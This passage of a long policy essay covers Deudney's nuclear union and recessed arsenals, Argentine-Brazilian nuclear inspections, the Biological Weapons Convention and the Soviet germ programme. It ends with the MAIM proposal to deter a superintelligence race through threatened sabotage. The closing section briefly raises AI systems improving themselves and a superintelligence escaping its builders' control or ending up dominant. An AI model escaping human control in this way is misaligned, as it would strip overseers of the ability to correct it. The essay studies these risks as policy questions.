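A longer rebuilding time does not shorten the cheater's lead, but it gives the others more warning. If they discover a violation after 14 days, a rebuilding time of 90 days leaves them 76 days to bargain, send inspectors or offer the cheater a way to back down. If rebuilding takes only 10 days, the cheater has a bomb before they know about the programme.

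A longer rebuilding time also magnifies any inequality between members. A cheater that needs 10 per cent less time than its rivals gains 9 days if they need 90, but 36 if they need 360. Deudney's requirement that the sites be alike is therefore essential to the design. It may also be hard to meet, because identical buildings do not guarantee equally skilled staff or equally good missiles. Members would be tempted to compete in rebuilding speed. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?* points out that in a crisis, a member that expected to be slower would have reason to start sooner.

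The example also assumes that the others respond on the day they discover the violation. If they spend 30 days arguing, the lead grows from 14 days to 44. Shared authority could cause such a delay, while a leader who is breaking the rules will not wait for a legislature. Members could let rebuilding begin automatically after a confirmed violation and require joint consent only for using the weapons, but then a false alarm could start a race to rebuild. Governments also often prefer not to find a violation, because finding one forces them to act. Ford cites the weapons inspector David Kay, who recalled that Allied inspectors ignored evidence of German violations of the Treaty of Versailles.

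Open withdrawal would be safer than cheating. When a member announces its departure, the others know immediately, so it gains no lead if they match its pace.

The worst case is a member that never gave up all its bombs. It would not need to rebuild, while the others would need 90 days to do so after they found out. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, wrote that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and he expected responsible governments to make sure they had some in a crisis. A government is unlikely to leave its plutonium unguarded, though, and inspectors could look for the guards and fences. But the inventory would never be exact. When the American government published an account of its plutonium in 1996, its records and measured stocks differed by 2.8 tonnes, enough for hundreds of bombs.

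### What a short lead is worth

Suppose a cheater with a 14-day lead finishes another bomb every two days after the first. By day 104 it has eight. If it needs two bombs to be confident of destroying one fortified site, it can destroy four sites. A rival with only four sites would be disarmed, but a rival with ten would keep six and could soon retaliate. With a 44-day lead, the cheater would have 23 bombs, enough to destroy all ten sites. The value of a lead depends on how many sites the victim has and how well they are protected.

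Schell thought it vital that the capacity to rebuild survive a first strike. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz, whom Ford cites, think deep tunnels could do much to protect it. Ford doubts tunnels are enough, because a working arsenal also needs assembly plants, delivery systems and communications, and losing any one of these could stop the rebuilding. To disable a loaded missile on a submarine at sea, an attacker has to find the submarine. If the warhead is in a bunker, the missile in a depot and the submarine in port, the attacker can choose the easiest of the three. It could also strike with conventional weapons, before it had a single bomb. Schelling adds that inspecting warhead stores reveals where they are. Monitoring that speeds up detection would therefore also help an attacker choose targets.

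Defences at the sites could help. They would be useless against a thousand warheads but might stop several out of eight, which is why Schell favoured them. But a cheater with defences of its own could stop the first few bombs its victim rebuilt, which was the problem the ABM Treaty had addressed.

Schelling worried less about peacetime cheating than about war. No nuclear weapons existed in 1939, yet one of the belligerents invented, built and used them before the war ended. In another major war, every government would have to assume that its enemies were rebuilding, and whoever finished first could attack the others' sites or demand their surrender. He concluded that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis". Michael Mazarr, who edited a book on virtual arsenals in 1997, replied that governments were highly unlikely to plan to fire weapons as fast as they assembled them. Ford sees little basis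 for that confidence, and he is right, because a government losing a war may not keep to its peacetime doctrine.

Schelling also mentioned a less violent possibility, that rivals might agree on a crash programme to build small deterrent forces under the inspections already in place. That would suit Deudney's wish for "graceful degradation", the engineering term for a system losing function gradually instead of failing all at once. If a crisis goes wrong today, thousands of warheads could be launched within an hour. In Schelling's scenario, the belligerents would have only a handful. A war with eight bombs might kill millions, but it would be far less likely to cause the worldwide harvest failure that Deudney fears from the smoke of many burning cities. The union might therefore make nuclear war more likely but much less destructive. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much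 more likely war would become, which nobody knows.

Virtual arsenals would also do little about conventional war. Rival states would remain rivals after abolishing nuclear weapons, a situation Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025) call "disarmed competition". Kenneth Waltz feared that an aggressor could seize a city such as Hamburg before anyone had rebuilt a weapon, then rely on its victims' reluctance to start a nuclear war to get it back. A weak state may also want the bomb to offset a neighbour's stronger army. Ford notes that other countries' ability to rebuild nuclear weapons would hardly deter such a state, because it might prefer a world of nuclear arsenals to permanent conventional inferiority.

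### Who would arrest a president?

Deudney says that the parallel constitutions would restrain members without "building and empowering a general enforcer". Yet he also wants uniform standards of policing, courts with universal jurisdiction over nuclear matters, and criminal law that applies to everyone, including heads of state, who would lose part of their immunity. The reasoning resembles Hamilton's argument in 1787 that law should apply to individuals because coercing a state means war. This approach works well enough for an engineer who smuggles plutonium, because his own police can arrest him, and so can any other member's police if he travels there.

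Foreign police could not arrest a president in Washington, Moscow or Beijing for ordering a secret bomb programme unless an army went with them. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children, but Mongolia, a member of the court, did not arrest him when he visited in September 2024.

The arrest would therefore have to come from inside the country. Generals would have to refuse the order, and judges and legislators would have to act against the person who gave it. This is possible where courts and legislatures can already defy the government, but the same constitutional clause would do little to restrain a leader who appoints and dismisses judges at will. Two members could adopt identical laws and both know that the laws restrained them to very different degrees.

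Craig argues in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that a union without a monopoly of force cannot stop a great power that cheats, and that a union with the means to find and disarm every cheater would become the hierarchy Deudney wants to avoid. He cites the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, who thought in 1946 that even a "99% guarantee" against cheating was not enough. He concludes that only a world state with a monopoly of war-making weapons would satisfy governments that had to disarm.

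His dilemma leaves out the response on which virtual arsenals depend, which is that the other members can rebuild their weapons without anyone commanding them to. That prospect may deter a cheater, but if deterrence fails, rebuilding cannot restore the union, because it leaves several states with nuclear weapons. The final penalty for a violation would be that the other members stop observing the rules too, much as under the American–Soviet treaties, though here the process would take months.

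Craig also argues that the union would amount to American domination, which Russia and China would reject. He relies partly on an article in which Deudney and John Ikenberry called for the United States to promote democracy abroad. The 2024 design does not depend on American leadership, which China's growth has made less plausible. But Craig's objection still applies to the parallel constitutions. A ruler whose power depends on having no independent courts would see any demand for them as a threat to his rule. Craig's alternative, a world state reached by compromise among the great powers, is no easier to achieve. A government that would not accept limits from its rivals is unlikely to hand all its weapons to a body it might not control.

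### Getting there

Inoguchi worried that the route to such a union might itself need violence or a rigid hierarchy, and he used the spread of nuclear weapons as an example. He wrote that governments that tolerate the spread encourage more of it, but punishing it requires somebody with the power to punish. He wondered whether the United States would take the lead as Elizabeth I of England had done, by establishing absolutism and weakening the older powers around her, in which case the union would have a ruler before it had any restraints.

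Deudney relies on successively deeper arms control, which would require neither conquest nor a powerful centre. He points to the end of the Cold War as evidence that ideas like his can influence governments. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons, partly under the influence of Soviet scientists who had exchanged ideas with Western physicists, and Ronald Reagan shared his dislike of them. The large cuts that followed were not imposed by force, but they depended on two unusual leaders holding office at the same time.

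The last steps would also be harder than the first. The strategist Herman Kahn, whom Ford quotes, thought that larger arsenals made cheating less dangerous. Ten hidden warheads hardly change the balance between rivals that have 1,000 each, but they give the cheater a monopoly if both sides are supposed to have none. Progress from 1,000 warheads to 100 therefore does not show that governments can safely go from 100 to zero, and they may reasonably stop short. Recessed arsenals are meant to make the final step less frightening, but members would have to build and test the sites before giving up the weapons that protect them.

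States without nuclear weapons could start now. Deudney suggests that supporters of the treaty banning nuclear weapons adopt the education, oaths and ceremonies among themselves, then invite and press the nuclear states to join. This would cost little and coerce nobody, but it would restrain only countries that have no bombs, and the nuclear states show little interest in joining. In *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) argues that the liberal international order has put maintaining the existing nuclear order ahead of removing the threat of nuclear war.

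Some reformers have expected a nuclear disaster to persuade people where argument had failed. Deudney once shared this hope, but by 2016 he had become less confident that "the deluge will lead to the covenant". Craig objects that the survivors of a global nuclear war might see the case for a world government, but too late. A smaller disaster could push states toward international control or toward arming themselves. The bombings of August 1945 led to a plan for international control within a year and a Soviet bomb within about four years.

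## Restraint with and without inspectors: Argentina and Brazil, and the ban on biological weapons

The members of Deudney's nuclear union would have to inspect one another's most sensitive sites for as long as the union lasted. Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants since 1992, and no other pair of countries does anything similar. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has nearly 190 members but has never had inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write it and then broke it on an enormous scale, and other governments could not prove this until the early 1990s.

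### Rivals with a common grievance

Argentina and Brazil had competed for influence in South America since colonial times. Relations were worst in the mid-1970s, when Brazil was planning the Itaipu dam on the Paraná River, upstream of a site where Argentina wanted to build its own. Both countries had military governments, neither had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both were working on ballistic missiles and ways to make nuclear explosives. According to *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor 2015), the CIA thought both had strong incentives to build a bomb.

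The two countries also shared a grievance against the exporters of nuclear technology. In 1974 the main exporters began to coordinate restrictions on what they sold, and from 1977 President Jimmy Carter pressed West Germany to withhold sensitive technology from Brazil. Argentina was having a similar quarrel with the United States over a reactor and a heavy-water plant. Spektor argues that officials in both countries came to see cooperation with each other as protection against this pressure. The two military governments settled the dispute over the river in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980.

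In 1983 Argentina told Brazil, before telling the public, that it had learned to enrich uranium. Brazil gave Argentina similar notice in 1987, when President José Sarney wrote personally to President Raúl Alfonsín that his country had also succeeded. That July Alfonsín showed Sarney the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, which Argentina had never opened to the public. Sarney invited him to Brazil's secret installation in São Paulo state the following April. Their successors, Carlos Menem of Argentina and Fernando Collor of Brazil, signed a further declaration at Foz do Iguaçu in November 1990. Its text, held by the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, lists five earlier joint statements on nuclear policy, beginning in 1985.

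The process continued even though Brazil hid an important part of its nuclear work. Its armed forces ran a "parallel" nuclear programme outside international inspection, and in 1986 the press revealed that they had dug shafts suitable for a nuclear test at Cachimbo, in the Amazon. The Brazilian government denied it until 1990. Argentine officials already knew about the site and decided not to let it stop the talks. The officials Spektor interviewed called their policy "strategic patience".

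### The agreement of 1991

The Foz do Iguaçu declaration created a common system of accounting for nuclear material and began reciprocal inspections, according to a chronology in Nuclear Engineering International. In July 1991, Argentina and Brazil signed a treaty in Guadalajara, Mexico, that limited them to peaceful uses of nuclear energy and set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

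The treaty bans every nuclear explosive, including any meant for digging canals or harbours. For years Brazil had insisted on its right to such "peaceful" explosions and rejected Argentine proposals to renounce them. The treaty's stated reason for the ban is that nobody can technically distinguish a peaceful nuclear explosive from a bomb. The negotiators forbade the whole class so that inspectors would not have to judge anyone's intentions, much as the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had proposed for uranium mines.

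Neither country controls ABACC. Its governing commission has two members from each, and the countries swap the posts of secretary and deputy secretary every year. An Argentine and a Brazilian official jointly lead every technical section, according to *Request for the inclusion of a supplementary item in the agenda* (Tropepi and Danese, 2025), in which the two countries' ambassadors seek United Nations observer status for ABACC. The commission must report any anomaly to both governments. It cannot punish anyone, but if one country seriously breaches the treaty, the other may suspend or end it.

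### Inspecting the neighbour's plants

Brazilian inspectors examine Argentine plants, and vice versa. Most of the inspectors work in their own country's nuclear industry and join ABACC only for particular missions. This makes them hard to fool, since an engineer who runs a fuel plant at home knows what one should look like. It also gives each government dozens of experts who have been inside the other's installations.

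An inspection is largely an audit. The operator declares how much uranium or plutonium the plant holds, and the inspectors compare the declaration with the books, then weigh and measure a sample of the material. They seal containers and leave cameras running so they can tell later whether anyone has moved something. They also wipe surfaces and send the dust to a laboratory, because a plant that has enriched uranium beyond the declared level usually leaves particles of it behind. On separate visits, they check that the building still matches its declared design, with no extra pipes or rooms. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives the following figures for the year.

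| | Argentina | Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities under safeguards | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Full checks of the inventory | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 | 47 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Visits to check the design | 39 | 22 | 61 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 | 543 |

Brazil has half as many facilities as Argentina but took up more than two-thirds of the inspectors' time. One reason is that inspectors had to be present almost continuously from April to September while the Angra 2 power station moved its used fuel into dry storage. ABACC found no evidence that either country had broken its commitments. It reports that in 2025 it carried out 119 inspections, up from 112, and had 98 inspectors on its list and 45 cameras installed.

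These inspections have outlasted several changes of government and some bad relations between presidents. Javier Milei of Argentina and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil have been open political enemies since Milei took office in December 2023. The inspectors kept visiting, and the two governments sent their joint request to the United Nations in August 2025.

### A third set of eyes

Two neighbours who inspect only each other could agree to overlook each other's violations. It was reasonable to suspect this of Argentina and Brazil, which had begun cooperating partly to keep outsiders away. They therefore signed a further agreement in December 1991 with ABACC and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear plants worldwide. The agreement took effect in March 1994.

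The *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (Centre for International Law, 1991) covers all nuclear material in both countries. The IAEA must verify ABACC's findings with its own measurements, though both agencies must avoid duplicating work. The two countries can object to individual IAEA inspectors, but if repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the matter goes to the IAEA's governing board. They can also have the IAEA study sensitive designs on their premises instead of handing over copies.

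Concern for secrecy has limited what inspectors see. When Brazil opened an industrial enrichment plant at Resende in 2004, it refused to let inspectors look directly at the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, because it feared industrial espionage. Inspectors can still measure what goes into the plant and what comes out. Both countries have declined the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which would let inspectors look more widely for undeclared work. Spektor reports that some Argentines oppose it because it could make ABACC redundant and close the one channel through which Argentina can "peep into" Brazil's programme.

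### The submarine

Brazil's navy has wanted a nuclear-powered submarine since the 1970s. Article 13 of the agreement with the IAEA lets a country use nuclear material to power one, under "special procedures" that the country must first negotiate. Brazil argued in a paper for a United Nations conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that propulsion is a military use of nuclear material that the treaties do not forbid.

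A nuclear submarine is awkward to inspect because its fuel is at sea for months, inside a hull whose workings the navy wants to keep secret. If officers diverted some of the fuel, inspectors might not find out until the submarine came home or the navy opened the reactor. InDepthNews reports that Brazil plans to enrich the fuel to about 4 per cent. Bombs normally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, so nobody could make a weapon directly from the submarine's fuel. But enriching natural uranium to 4 per cent takes well over half the work of enriching it to 90, so anyone with a hidden enrichment plant would save time by starting with that fuel.

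Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it had decided to seek talks on the special procedures. Preliminary talks began in May 2022, the day after Brazil submitted a proposal. The agency's director general reported in *Naval nuclear propulsion* (IAEA, 2024) that the talks would continue "for the foreseeable future". At a land-based prototype of the reactor, the IAEA, ABACC and Brazil had tested a way to check the design without exposing what Brazil considers secret. According to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, the navy will first run the prototype's machinery on steam from an ordinary boiler, and only later on nuclear fuel. Japan noted in November 2025 that the talks had sped up (Shimizu, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, 2025). Australia, which plans to buy nuclear submarines, supported sending any arrangement to the board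 (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*).

The negotiators have time. *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that the submarine is 13 years late and that the navy says it needs another $194 million a year. But the subject is politically sensitive. *Bomba, urânio e submarino nuclear* (Silva and Kawaguti, 2026) reported in August that both the submarine and a Brazilian atomic bomb had come up in the debate over sovereignty during the 2026 election campaign.

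Spektor quotes a 2009 American diplomatic cable in which Argentine officials said that if Brazil left ABACC or built a bomb, they would respond with an advanced but peaceful project, such as a nuclear-powered icebreaker, to show what they could do. This would warn Brazil without Argentina building a weapon, and the recessed arsenals in Deudney's union are meant to work in much the same way.

### Was there anything to restrain?

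Neither country had a bomb in 1991, and historians disagree about whether either was seriously trying to build one. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers, says Brazil had a weapons programme that ended in 1990. Spektor finds that some Brazilian officers wanted to build a weapon eventually but never had much influence, and that the navy, which won the competition for funding, argued against building one. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concludes that the two countries' political rivalry never became a nuclear one.

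The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* draws the opposite lesson from the same meeting of former negotiators. It argues that the crises over the dam, Argentina's enrichment announcement and the Cachimbo shafts could each have started a race, and that Alfonsín and Sarney prevented an arms race by choosing to trust each other.

The documents support the first reading, since Brazilian officials who considered the possibility of an Argentine bomb showed little alarm. But they do not settle the matter, because few papers on the Brazilian military's programme have come to light, and retired diplomats may remember being calmer than they were. Spektor thinks ABACC has managed mutual suspicion without removing the possibility of future competition.

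Others credit the return of civilian government, in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, but this probably explains how far the cooperation went better than why it started. The military governments had already settled the dispute over the river and begun nuclear cooperation. The civilian presidents used the nuclear talks to bring their own armed forces under control, and they had little money for secret projects. Under them, the plants opened to foreign visitors and the inspections began.

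These objections limit what the case can show about Deudney's theory. Neither country could destroy the other, so by his standards anarchy between them would have been tolerable. Neither had to give up a weapon the other lacked, which spared them the dispute over timing that did so much damage in 1946. Their experience is good evidence that rivals can make mutual inspection routine and that it can reassure them before they start an arms race, but much weaker evidence that inspection could persuade nuclear powers to disarm.

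### A ban defined by purpose

Argentina and Brazil also renounced biological weapons in 1991, in the Mendoza Agreement. They created no agency to check that promise, and neither did the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975.

The Convention was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons. Its parties may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also may not have weapons or equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of germs in war but not their possession.

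Whether the ban covers an organism depends on its intended use, because medicine needs the same organisms that are used in weapons. A country that wants a vaccine against anthrax has to grow anthrax. If it fears an attack, it may also want to know how the spores drift through a building and which masks stop them, and someone planning an attack would want the same knowledge. The Convention therefore allows small quantities and defensive work, but it sets no limit in grams and does not mention research.

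The negotiators left inspection out of the Biological Weapons Convention partly because the Soviet government had long refused inspectors on its territory. American officials also doubted that inspectors could find a small laboratory, and they thought the matter less urgent after President Richard Nixon ended the country's own offensive programme in 1969. Nixon's advisers had considered germs an unreliable weapon that a country with nuclear missiles did not need. A party that suspects a violation can consult the others or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

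### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme as it joined the ban. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which officially made drugs and vaccines, alongside the army's existing laboratories. Estimates of the programme's total workforce reach about 60,000. Its staff worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, and tried to breed strains that resist antibiotics. Ken Alibek, who managed a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan and later became Biopreparat's deputy head, said the factory could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax within months of an order to mobilise.

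Biopreparat's civilian work helped to hide its weapons work, because drug companies also use large fermenters, freeze-dryers and sealed laboratories. American intelligence agencies suspected several sites from satellite photographs, but the photographs couldn't show what was being grown inside. Governments learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Alibek left for the United States in 1992.

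### How investigators explained Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. When the American government asked about the deaths the following year, Soviet officials blamed infected meat. This was plausible, since anthrax occurs naturally among livestock in the region. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons, at first thought the explanation might be true.

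Local pathologists Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg had evidence against the infected-meat explanation. They had kept tissue from the autopsies, although the security police had seized hospital records. In 1993, they and American colleagues described damage centred on the lymph nodes deep in the chest, where inhaled spores take hold. People who eat infected meat usually show the worst damage in the gut.

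Meselson's team went to the city in 1992 and 1993 and asked victims' families where each person had been during the day in early April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran south-east from a military laboratory to the edge of the city. If meat had been the cause, cases should have clustered around the shops that sold it. Sheep and cattle had also died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in this direction on 2 April and on almost no other day around then. The team concluded in *Science* in 1994 that spores had escaped from the laboratory on 2 April.

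President Boris Yeltsin had already admitted in 1992 that military work had caused the deaths. The published proof came fifteen years after the accident, and the investigation could succeed only after the Soviet Union had collapsed and foreign scientists were free to go door to door. The accident was also an unusually visible clue, because a programme that had maintained its filters would have left no victims to map.

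### The protocol of 2001

The discoveries of the early 1990s persuaded many governments that the Convention needed inspectors. They began negotiating a protocol in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman of the talks had produced a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required countries to declare certain facilities, such as their defence laboratories and those that handle the most dangerous germs, and created an organisation to visit some of them at random and investigate accusations.

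In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the whole approach behind it. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheaters but would put defence and trade secrets at risk. Supporters replied that inspectors didn't need to catch every violation, because a government that had to explain its large fermenters to visiting experts every few years would find cheating harder and would have to involve more people in the lie.

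Iraq's record partly supports both positions. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations gave inspectors far wider powers in Iraq than the protocol would have. They visited a plant at Al Hakam that Iraq said made animal feed, but they needed four years to make the government admit that it had produced anthrax there. Records exposed the programme by showing that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the food for bacteria, which was far more than its hospitals could have used. Determined inspectors can therefore uncover a large programme if they have enough time, but a small one might have escaped them.

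In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the American government had secretly built a small germ factory in Nevada, using equipment anyone could buy, to learn whether terrorists could do the same without attracting attention. The factory made only a harmless relative of the anthrax bacterium. American officials considered the work defensive and lawful, but a foreign inspector who found the factory would have had difficulty telling whether they were right.

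### The talks in 2025 and 2026

The Convention's parties are supposed to send each other annual declarations about their laboratories and outbreaks, but many don't, and no one checks the contents. A staff of about four people supports the treaty. The American government maintains that Russia and North Korea have active biological weapons programmes, which both deny. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running a military programme in Ukraine's public-health laboratories and became the first country to use the Convention's right of complaint to the Security Council. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

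Later that year the parties created a working group to strengthen the Convention, with compliance and verification on its agenda, and hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban with an AI-based verification system. The parties had not agreed on any verification system by the end of the year, and in 2026 the Convention still has no inspectors. The group's mandate runs until the next review conference, which must take place by the end of 2027.

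AI might help analysts notice unusual purchases or patterns of disease across many countries. But it cannot examine a laboratory that its owner keeps out of the data, so governments would still have to negotiate access.

### Telling forbidden work from permitted work

Uranium is easier to police than anthrax partly because enriching it for a bomb changes it measurably. Power-station fuel and bomb material contain different proportions of two kinds of uranium atom, and an instrument can measure the proportions in a speck of dust. An anthrax spore in a vaccine laboratory may be identical to one in a weapons plant, so inspectors have to judge from the surroundings, such as the size of the fermenters or a chamber for testing bomblets, and the owner can usually offer an innocent explanation.

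Quantities are also easier to track in a nuclear plant. If a kilogram of enriched uranium disappears, the books stay a kilogram short until someone finds it, whereas missing bacteria can be replaced by growing more. Twenty doublings turn a gram into about a tonne, and under ideal conditions some bacteria double in less than an hour. Growth on that scale takes a factory days or weeks, but an inspector who counts vials in a freezer learns almost nothing about how much the owner could have by the next month.

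The speed of detection matters as much as visibility, as the calculation of detection delay showed for Deudney's union. The IAEA sets its inspection schedule by how long a cheater would need to turn each material into a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, but allows up to a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work. A similar schedule for germs would require permanent inspectors in thousands of laboratories. Negotiators who want to limit the training of AI models will have to establish how AI training compares with nuclear material and germs.

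The Soviet violation lasted so long partly because discovering it earlier would have changed little. Biological weapons gave the Soviet Union no clear advantage over rivals that could answer any attack with nuclear missiles, and the United States and Britain did not restart their own programmes when they learned of the violation. A treaty without inspectors can survive cheating of this kind, but relying on one would be far more dangerous if the first successful cheater could disarm or dominate everyone else.

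Without inspections, an honest party also could not prove its innocence. Alibek recalled that Soviet officials justified their programme by insisting that the Americans had never ended theirs. In December 1991, when his own programme was almost twenty years old, he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found abandoned buildings and peaceful laboratories where he had expected weapons plants.

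## Deterring a race to superintelligence by threat of sabotage

Superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people in nearly every domain, might let its first owner dominate other states, which the Soviet Union's secret germ weapons did not let it do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says world politics could then pass from anarchy to hierarchy, with either the winning state or the AI itself at the top. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, predicted that rival states would disable any AI project that seemed about to give one country dominance, and that the prospect of sabotage would deter governments from seeking it. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual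 assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack.

### The threat and its safeguards

The argument starts from the fear that a small lead could grow very quickly. This could happen through what the three call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. A country a few months ahead when this began might end up far enough ahead to build weapons nobody could resist. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja 2025), a reply to critics, argues that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Even allies would have reason to worry, because the country that built it might lose control of it.

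The threatened response escalates in steps. Governments would spy on one another's projects, then covertly sabotage a threatening one, then openly attack it through computer networks, and strike its data centres only as a last resort. Each step would warn the other government of the next and give it time to stop.

Several measures are meant to keep this threat from causing the war it is supposed to prevent. Governments would discuss in advance which activities would provoke sabotage. They would put data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and learn to tell a dangerous project from one that merely runs consumer services. They would avoid fortifying their projects so heavily that rivals suspected a bid for dominance. Over time, inspections would replace some spying.

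*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the prediction that states will deter a race to superintelligence by threatening sabotage from the recommendation that they should. To assess the prediction, Delaney treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If so, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months and, if that happened, 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about 25 per cent. Raising each estimate to 80 per cent would give just over 50 per cent, so the list of conditions is more useful than the total.

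China might also prefer to let the Americans do the expensive research and then steal it. A wrecked project leaves little to copy.

### Four differences from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | Threatened AI sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What the target could lose | Its cities and much of its population | An AI project, or months or years of progress |
| When the threatening side must act | After an attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
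| Whether both sides can see the trigger | Usually, though early-warning systems give false alarms | Doubtful, because much of the progress is in software and ideas |
| What happens if the target can hide or recover | It can retaliate, so waiting is safer | It can escape the threat, so waiting is more dangerous |

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, objected in 2025 that the threat of sabotage might not deter a government from continuing its programme, because it would lose about as much by halting the programme itself as by having a rival wreck it. It may as well continue and risk sabotage.

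A hypothetical example shows how reliable sabotage would have to be to deter a race. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a government. If the government races, it gains 100 unless its rival disables the project. If it holds back, it gains nothing, and its rival may still sabotage it by mistake.

racing = 100 × chance of escaping sabotage − loss × chance of sabotage

holding back = −loss × chance of mistaken sabotage

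| Loss from sabotage | Chance of sabotage if racing | Chance of mistaken sabotage if holding back | Value of racing | Value of holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 5% | −8 | −1 | Hold back |
| 20 | 80% | 5% | +4 | −1 | Race |
| 20 | 90% | 60% | −8 | −12 | Race |
| 1,000 | 20% | 5% | −120 | −50 | Hold back |

With a loss of 20, the rival has to stop nearly every racer. A loss of 1,000, closer to the scale of nuclear war, deters even when it is unlikely. The third row shows that indiscriminate sabotage does not deter racing, because restraint no longer provides any safety.

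Sabotage thus deters mainly by making a race likely to fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. But denial works poorly when an attempt costs little, as Mueller points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). A frontier AI project costs billions of dollars, but companies would build most of the data centres for commercial reasons anyway, so the extra cost of trying for superintelligence could be modest.

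Other critics say that MAIM has no equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that neither side could improve on by changing its own, because any chance of winning an unlimited prize justifies racing, whatever the rival threatens. But if racing is always the best choice, then two racing governments are in equilibrium, though a dangerous one. An unlimited prize would also defeat every treaty, so it is no reason to prefer another policy to MAIM.

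*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a more careful model of the race. In a nuclear standoff, it calculates, a government would strike first only if it stood to gain more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D is the damage from a nuclear war and I is the cost of acting. If π is one in ten and I is negligible, the gain has to exceed nine times the damage. In a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental tasks, D does not affect the decision. Waiting does nothing to prevent a disaster that the rival may cause anyway, so a worse disaster gives a government no extra reason to wait. The model covers racing but not sabotage. MAIM adds that option, which gives a government that can stop its rival an alternative to joining the race.

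### Striking before it is too late

A government with a second-strike capability can wait out a crisis, but one that relies on sabotage may lose the ability to act once its rival has superintelligence. That risk fully restores the incentive to strike first that Hobbes described.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is pre-emption and argue that critics should not judge it by the standards of retaliation. They say it can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But China, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons. Attribution also matters to the victim, because a government may blame a rival when a bug causes its training run to fail.

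In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses Cold War logic. In his view, the nuclear peace held because neither side could launch a successful first strike. The ABM Treaty left both countries exposed so that each could retaliate, but MAIM would leave data centres open to attack so that either side could strike first.

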